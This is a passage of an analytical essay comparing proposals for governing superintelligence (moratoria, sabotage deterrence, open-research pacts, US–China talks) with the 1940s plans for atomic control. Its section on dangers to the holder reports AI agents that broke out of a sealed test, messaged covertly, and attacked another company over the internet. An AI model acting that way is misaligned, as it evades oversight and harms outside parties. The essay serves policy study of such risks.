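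Miotti's plan would also allow a monopoly later. The agency would study the most powerful systems and could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. It would then probably be the only organization that knew how. The Atomic Development Authority was to have a similar monopoly on research into atomic explosives, so Miotti's plan would eventually raise the same worries about who controlled the agency.

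The idea gained a wider following in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signers included Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

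In June 2026 Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, made the case again in Persuasion. He wanted the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement. Countries in the agreement would deter outsiders with sanctions, export controls and intelligence cooperation.

Under a ban, nobody would have the technology, so there would be no holder to distrust. The most doubtful assumption is that the technology can be kept from everyone. Miotti argues that it can, because a few firms control the necessary equipment. One company in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company. The data centers use as much power as small cities, and researchers have used free satellite images to track the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

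Groves's ore-buying partnership had a similar advantage in 1945, but Miotti is more candid than Groves was about how long such an advantage would last. He expects better algorithms and smaller chips to reduce the resources needed to build dangerous AI. Within a few years, he thinks, the amount needed could be too small for anyone to monitor, and he wants governments to act before then.

He also argues that no country has an interest in building something that could overpower its own security forces. This is his best answer to the problem of cheating. If he is right, a state that cheated on his ban would destroy itself, rather than gain a usable weapon as it would have by cheating on Gromyko's. But this would deter only governments that believe him. A government that thought it could control superintelligence would have the usual reasons to cheat, and would gain more by cheating if others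 kept their word.

When people call a ban unrealistic, Miotti answers that they said the same of nuclear nonproliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970, and it let five countries keep their bombs. The treaty is a good precedent for keeping a technology from most of the world, but not for getting the leading countries to give it up.

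### Threatening force

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through covert action and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing the data centers. Each government would know this and so would not try.

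MAIM is meant to prevent a monopoly. Hendrycks and his co-authors object to an American Manhattan Project for AI because they doubt that China would let the United States pull ahead without responding. But they want the major powers to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states, so they would accept several powers having it and exclude everyone else.

The commitment problem explains why a threat of sabotage might be credible. In the 1940s it gave the leader a reason to attack a rival that was catching up, but here it gives the lagging country a reason to attack the leader. Suppose two countries now share something worth 1 equally, and the lagging country expects to get nothing once the leader has superintelligence, whatever the leader promises now. If the lagging country waits, it gets 0.5 now and 0 later. If it sabotages the leader's project, it has a probability *q* of keeping its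 half later as well, but it loses *c*, mainly from retaliation.

Sabotage is worthwhile when 0.5*q* is greater than *c*. With a cost of 0.1, any chance of success above 20 percent is enough. With a cost of 0.5, even certain success brings no gain.

The threat therefore deters only if sabotage is likely to work and retaliation is likely to be mild. A nuclear-armed state that leads in AI can threaten a harsh response, and it can make sabotage less likely to work by dispersing or hiding its computers. Yet if sabotage is reliable and carries little risk, a nervous government may use it too early.

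The weak premise is again that the world can avoid a catastrophe before it reaches safety, even though several countries would have advanced AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that governments can reduce the danger by agreeing in advance which actions count as escalation, building data centers far from cities, and letting rivals see enough of a project to know that it is not a bid for dominance.

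In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND considers the same problem from the viewpoint of a country that might be attacked. He stresses that leaders act on what they believe. Even if AI could never disarm a nuclear power, leaders might attack a rival they feared was about to use it that way. He describes three ways to avert an attack: making it likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, and offering rewards such as transparency or shared technology. Retaliation works badly against a cyberattack or an assassination when nobody can identify who did it. This is a serious difficulty for MAIM, whose early steps depend on covert sabotage.

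Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, would have governments enforce a ban on it by force. In Time magazine in March 2023, he wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, even at the risk of war. Groves considered the same kind of attack in 1946, but he wanted to keep the bomb for the United States and its closest allies, while Yudkowsky does not want anyone to have superintelligence. His proposal is less self-serving, but a government whose data center was threatened might not believe that. He argues, much as Russell did, that the alternative is worse than a war.

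### Spreading the capability

The most detailed alternative to a monopoly is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing and delay superintelligence until 2040. Governments make all AI research public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and the major powers deliberately accept "mutually assured compute destruction", meaning they could destroy each other's computing capacity. The group calls this "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

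The group opposes a monopoly even if someone works out how to control AI. It argues that for some months a few people, or even one, would command the only superintelligences and could use them to take over the world. It suspects that the heads of the leading companies understand this and continue because each thinks he would use the power more responsibly than his rivals. It also does not expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead or to slow down alone for safety, both of which Aschenbrenner was counting on.

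Plan A thus rejects the idea that one holder is safest, mainly on the grounds that no candidate can be trusted. It must also reject the claim that two armed rivals are more dangerous than one, and this position can be challenged. Stafford and colleagues (2022), in a model of technology races that Hatz reviews, found that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and Plan A would create dozens of them. Public research would also help any government or group that secretly broke the agreement.

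The AI Futures Project replies that open research would let competing countries see what the others were doing and enforce limits on them. That is plausible as long as the agreement holds, but if it broke down, the world would have many more capable developers than before. Like the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants, the group asks critics to compare its plan with the real alternatives rather than with a future free of hard choices.

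The deal also has to come in time. In the scenario, governments carry it out only at the last moment, and in 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing is close to offering such terms.

### What analysts take from the failure of 1946

Boudreaux and his colleagues at RAND (2025) think the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. As Hatz reports, they warn that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Aschenbrenner's offer to China would have locked in an American lead openly, and an American majority in an organization like Intelsat would do so less openly. Plan A avoids the problem by letting others catch up, and its mutual vulnerability resembles the condition that Boudreaux and his colleagues think made the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible. But they also think governments would first need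 a shared idea of what a stable balance in AI looks like, which nobody has supplied.

Zaidi and Dafoe take some encouragement from the 1940s. Proposals that would normally seem naive became official policy, and people supported them for very different reasons. Hard-headed supporters could be found and were perhaps necessary. The October 2025 statement fits this pattern, since Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed it alongside Rice and Bannon. In the 1940s, however, such support disappeared quickly once it required concessions. Baruch's team backed international control only as long as the United States made no substantial compromise, and signing a statement takes even less commitment than that.

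They also warn that secrecy can make policy worse by keeping officials from hearing good advice and making rivals less willing to cooperate. This counts against a secret national project and in favor of Plan A's openness. They draw another lesson from the atomic scientists, many of whom spent 1946 fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American program and had little time left to examine the plans for international control. Specialists who spend their energy on domestic AI laws could make the same mistake.

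Hatz reviewed 43 studies that use nuclear history to think about AI. She found that most of the history's value does not depend on the two technologies being alike. Writers take concepts such as deterrence from it, learn what has failed, and cite the radical plans of the 1940s to show that governments can seriously consider such proposals. Since she chose studies that draw on the nuclear case, her review cannot show how many scholars think the comparison is a mistake.

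*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that the nuclear framework raises unrealistic expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular industries. The paper was partly a response to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had called for an international institution to govern AI. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) is more open to the comparison, suggesting that a structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. Miotti's argument about chips and data centers is meant to show that superintelligence meets those conditions for now.

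### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold talks on AI, which the American side calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump's officials use "superintelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

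In a speech that month, Bessent said the dialogue aimed to set up a direct channel for the two governments to warn each other of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). They would also compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge of the technology. He expected the two sides to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

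Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. Bessent told an interviewer the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, and that this had "nothing to do with competition". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance. The Chinese foreign ministry's account was vaguer. It mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is unclear whether the dialogue has held a formal session.

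Neither government has described anything in these talks that amounts to shared control. Trump came close to ruling it out in Shenzhen, where he called superintelligence "almost completely good" and said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). China talks more about cooperation. It proposed a world AI cooperation organization in 2025, and Xi has said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". But his offers have mostly been of open-source models and help for poorer countries, which would spread the technology without putting it under a common authority.

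In 1946 the United States, which held the atomic monopoly, at least proposed international ownership, whereas the country leading in AI now opposes even international regulation. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

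## Differences between atomic weapons and AI that change the lessons

The proposals for AI repeat the arguments of the 1940s, but AI differs from the bomb in ways that strengthen some of those arguments and weaken others. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recommend studying the atomic case, but they also list eleven ways in which it is a poor analogy for AI. At least one is out of date, because they described AI as broadly held and public, and companies now keep most of the leading models to themselves.

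### Chips instead of ore

Groves's buyers could not corner the world's uranium, because Stalin was willing to mine poor ore at any cost. Advanced AI chips, by contrast, have to be manufactured, and the supply depends on the two companies behind Miotti's argument, the chipmaker TSMC in Taiwan and its Dutch supplier, ASML. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who argue that this narrow supply chain gives governments a hold over AI that they don't have over data or algorithms. Backovsky and Bryson respond in *Going Nuclear?* to the objection that software is too ephemeral to control. They argue that all computing takes space, time and energy, and that American export controls on chips already resemble the controls on some nuclear equipment.

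A country that wants its own supply of advanced chips has to reproduce factories that took decades to develop, which is much harder than mining low-grade uranium ore. Older chips are the closest equivalent to low-grade ore, and they can do much of the same work with enough of them and enough electricity. A government that spent as freely as Stalin did could make some progress in AI with older chips.

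In the longer run, AI looks harder to control than the bomb. A plutonium bomb needs a few kilograms of metal, and better designs can reduce that only so far. Nobody knows of a similar minimum for AI, so the computing power it needs, whose decline worries Miotti, could fall much further. Sastry and colleagues concede that chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

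For some years, a few countries could probably restrict chips better than the Combined Development Trust restricted ore. That strengthens the case for a monopoly, but the United States could not enforce one alone, since it owns neither TSMC nor ASML. The United States similarly depended on Belgium and Britain in 1945.

### Stealing the finished product

Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, but Soviet engineers still needed four years to build the plants and make the plutonium. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. Whoever copies the file has the finished product and can run it at once on suitable chips, with far fewer of them than training required. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues found no direct nuclear parallel to the spread of weights and thought this spread might undermine controls on hardware.

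Governments have little experience of stopping this kind of leak. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, points out that export controls have worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. His article is about the ban on foreign users of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban can stop a company from serving customers, but it has no effect on a copy that someone has already taken.

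A stolen model goes out of date. The thief gets one version, not the ability to train the next, so he has to keep stealing to keep up. The Soviets needed to steal the plutonium design only once. The thief also needs many more chips to run a million copies than to run ten. Theft still badly weakens the case for a monopoly, because one successful break-in could give a rival a working model in a day, while Stalin needed espionage and four years of construction to get a bomb.

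### Four years and four months

The American monopoly lasted 49 months, counting from the Trinity test. The research group Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on an index that combines many tests. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, where the best open model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

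The AI figure is worse for a would-be monopolist than the difference in length suggests. After 49 months, only one other government had a bomb, whereas anybody with enough computing power can run a comparable AI model after four months. Several companies also compete closely to build the most capable models, so none has a monopoly at the moment.

The figure could understate the lead a determined government might achieve. Developers can tune their models for public tests, which would make open models look closer than they are, and a secret project could be ahead of anything on the market. Companies could also stop publishing weights. But even an eight-month lead gives its holder little time to use for safety. A three-month pause would have used up about 6 percent of the American atomic lead, but it would use up three-quarters of a four-month AI lead if the followers kept going.

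A four-month lead could still matter a great deal if AI greatly speeds up AI research, as Aschenbrenner expects. The leader would then have the strongest reason to hurry just when a pause would be most useful.

### Companies and their customers

In 1946 Congress gave the government ownership of the atomic industry, which had no customers. By contrast, Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb* that OpenAI's ChatGPT gained 100 million users within months of its release in 2022. By 2022, companies were releasing nearly all of the significant new AI models, according to Chesterman (2025) in *Silicon Sovereigns*. Only three of the dozens that Stanford University tracked came from anyone else. In 2021 the American government set aside $1.5 billion for non-defense academic research on AI, about what Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory alone.

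Whoever took sole control of AI would therefore have to take it from companies and explain to their customers why they were losing it. This is a serious drawback of both a national monopoly and an international one. An authority could reduce the disruption by letting people use the models while it alone trained them. But it would then control a tool that much of the economy depends on, giving it a kind of power over daily life that the Atomic Development Authority would never have had.

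Private ownership also means that a company could gain a monopoly by getting far enough ahead, without any government deciding that it should. *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published by War on the Rocks in September 2026, raises the same concern as Aschenbrenner, that a company has few checks on its chief executive, who answers to investors and not to voters.

Washington also cannot count on AI companies to do as it says. When Anthropic objected to uses of its models in autonomous weapons and surveillance, the Defense Department called the company a "supply chain risk", and courts found the action unlawful, according to War on the Rocks. DuPont, by contrast, ran Hanford on a government contract, did not own the plutonium, and could not have withheld it.

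International bodies are no better prepared. UNAEC had to deal only with governments, but regulating AI also involves companies. Chesterman notes that the UN General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, in March 2024, merely "encourages" companies to obey the law.

### Telling dangerous work from safe work

The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants could define dangerous activities because bombs need particular materials. AI has no similar line between dangerous and safe activities. An AI that can find a flaw in a program so its owner can fix it can also find the flaw for an attacker. Anthropic at first shared Mythos 5 only with users it trusted, so they could patch their systems.

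Companies also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, which resembles denaturing nuclear fuel. This training works less well because someone who has the weights can often undo it cheaply, whereas reversing denaturing would have required a large isotope separation plant.

Regulators can set a size threshold, controlling the largest training runs and leaving small systems free. That would spare most businesses, but size is only a rough guide to danger, and the threshold would have to keep changing. These problems weaken the case for an owner like the Atomic Development Authority and push a monopoly toward the total control that the consultants had rejected.

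### Seeing a violation

American planes picked up debris from the first Soviet test within five days, but training an AI model leaves no debris. Satellites can photograph a large data center but cannot show what the computers inside are working on, and a stolen model could run in an ordinary data center.

Hatz describes a more hopeful view from Baker, who studied how well inspection had worked in nuclear arms control. Baker thought checking an AI treaty might become no harder than checking a nuclear one, provided inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. This is plausible for the largest training projects, which need many chips running for months. Inspecting chips would offer much less protection against improved algorithms or someone running a copy of a trained model.

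The transparency–security trade-off is also likely to be worse for AI. An inspector at a plutonium plant could weigh the plutonium and learn fairly little else, but one who examines a data center's work may see a company's trade secrets or an army's plans. Ding, whom Hatz also reviews, found a similar difficulty in U.S. deliberations over sharing nuclear safety technology with Moscow and Beijing. The more complex the technology, the more the two sides had to trust each other, because explaining it could expose sensitive information.

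Weak verification makes an international monopoly or a ban harder to trust. It also makes a national monopoly harder to confirm. Truman learned within weeks that the United States had lost its monopoly, but a government that thought it alone had superintelligence might be wrong for some time.

### AI without a Hiroshima

By late 1945 the world knew that atomic bombs destroyed cities, whereas the evidence of AI's dangers consists mostly of warnings and of incidents in testing. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian translation of an essay from the American magazine of that name, mentions recent reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that their models had left test environments and gained unauthorized access to the internet. The reports caused alarm in Washington, but the incidents were remote from most people's lives and did no large-scale harm. According to the essay, they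 are therefore unlikely to sustain the political pressure that lasting oversight requires.

An AI monopoly would be harder to set up because its advocates would first have to prove the danger. But Hiroshima demonstrated the danger of the bomb and still did not produce an agreement. It led many Americans to consider international control, and it led Stalin to start a crash program two weeks later. An AI disaster could likewise increase support for control while speeding up rival programs, if it also showed what the technology could do for a government that mastered it. The failed negotiations of 1946 are a reason to doubt the hope that a limited catastrophe would bring governments to their senses.

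### Whether second place is safe

Beyond a certain number, additional atomic bombs add little to deterrence. Suppose each of a country's warheads has a 10 percent chance of surviving a surprise attack and reaching a city. With 10 warheads, the chance that at least one gets through is 65 percent. With 50 it is more than 99 percent, so another 450 would add less than one percentage point. The Soviet Union could therefore make itself fairly safe without matching the American arsenal.

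Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which the strategic value of AI levels off in this way. In a contest between computer attackers and defenders, for instance, a good system may be little use against a better one. Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) warns that superior AI could even threaten nuclear deterrence, and notes that planners have long studied attacks to cripple an enemy's nuclear forces before it can retaliate. Fearon's doubts that anybody would dare rely on such an untested operation are a strong answer to this warning, but they apply to nuclear forces and not to economic or political domination.

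If AI's value does keep rising, a monopoly is worth more to the country that has one. It is also more frightening to other countries, and a rival that could never feel safe in second place would have more reason to sabotage the leader. Since both the benefit of a monopoly and the risk of war before a country achieves it increase, this difference does not settle the case for or against one.

### A danger to the holder

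An atomic bomb can be involved in an accident, but unlike an AI system, it cannot find its own way out of the place where it is kept. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, in what was supposed to be a sealed environment. War on the Rocks reports that the agents set up an unauthorized message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Without instructions from any person, they then found a weakness that let them onto the internet and attacked another company, Hugging Face, for information that would help with their assigned task.

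The incident shows that a leading developer could not keep its own systems inside a test, though it does not show that the agents wanted power. War on the Rocks concludes that keeping nuclear weapons under control looks much easier. Zaidi and Dafoe had expected this difference in 2021, because a bomb or a power plant does not adapt to what its operators do.

The monopoly-for-security argument therefore needs a fifth premise for AI, that the holder can control the technology itself. Truman could largely take that for granted. But the risk of losing control is also a new reason to have few holders. If each developer independently had a 2 percent chance per year of a catastrophic loss of control, ten developers would have about an 18 percent chance per year of at least one. A single developer would be safer than the ten unless its own risk was more than about nine times that of each of them.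 It might be more careful without competitors, but its secrecy might keep outsiders from catching its mistakes.

By the same reasoning, having no developer is better than having one, if a ban can hold. People who trusted the United States in the 1940s had no strong reason to want its bombs gone, but someone today could trust the American government completely and still not want it to build superintelligence.

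### Whether the comparison is worth making

An important difference between AI and atomic weapons is that AI lacks the conditions that have made nuclear inspection work. IAEA inspectors count materials that are hard to make and that governments own or closely regulate, whereas AI developers are mostly private companies in a hurry, working with software that anyone can copy. An AI agency modeled on the IAEA would therefore have its structure without the conditions it depends on. The essay in Minval Politika adds that the comparison overstates the nuclear record by including successes that scholars still dispute and that may not last.

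The comparison may also encourage a race. Chris Wright, the American energy secretary, called the contest in AI "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. An official who thinks in those terms is likely to expect the contest to end in a monopoly, and to overlook how briefly the American atomic monopoly lasted.

Hatz replies that an analogy can teach through its differences, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why. Her best example is the criticism of an "IAEA for AI". When researchers saw that inspectors could not count software the way they count plutonium, they looked for something inspectors could count, and settled on chips. She also admits that AI is changing so fast that a different part of nuclear history may become the most relevant before researchers finish studying the current one.

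Her defense of the analogy works for research, where people can check each difference. It is weaker for speeches that use "Manhattan Project" as a reason to spend money and hurry. She does not claim otherwise, and argues that scholars should keep examining the analogy because policymakers will use it anyway.

Backovsky and Bryson think critics pay too much attention to the technology and too little to the institution. They point to 2003, when Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, contradicted the United States at the Security Council over weapons in Iraq. This is some evidence against Moscow's fear in 1946 that the United States would in practice run any control body. But the United States invaded Iraq anyway, so the episode is better evidence that an international agency can be independent than that it can restrain a great power.

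### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson of the atomic case | With AI | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secrecy delays rivals without stopping them | Survives | Leads are shorter and copying is easier |
| A rival will refuse a deal that keeps it permanently behind | Survives | The objection was political and did not depend on the technology |
| Whoever opens up first is exposed | Survives | A country cannot take back what others have learned about its data centers |
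| Inspection can help an attacker | Survives | Data centers mix military, commercial and civilian work |
| A determined government can get around control of the scarce input | Weakens | Chip factories are harder to reproduce than mines, at least for some years |
| An owner can take the dangerous work and leave the rest free | Weakens | The same model does both |
| A shocking new weapon wins official support for radical plans | Weakens | AI has had no Hiroshima |
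| Rivals can live side by side once each can retaliate | Weakens | AI's value may not level off, and a system may act without orders |
| A stolen design is of little use without factories | Reverses | A stolen model is the finished product |
| The holder has little to fear from its own weapon | Reverses | Developers have already lost control of systems in tests |
| Domestic control should not distract from international control | Reverses | Private companies own the leading models |

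The last row is the most open to dispute because it goes against the lesson Zaidi and Dafoe drew from the atomic scientists. In the October 2026 podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. They are probably right about AI. Truman could offer to hand over Hanford and Oak Ridge because the government already owned them. To make the same offer with the leading AI models, a president would first have to get them from the companies that own them.
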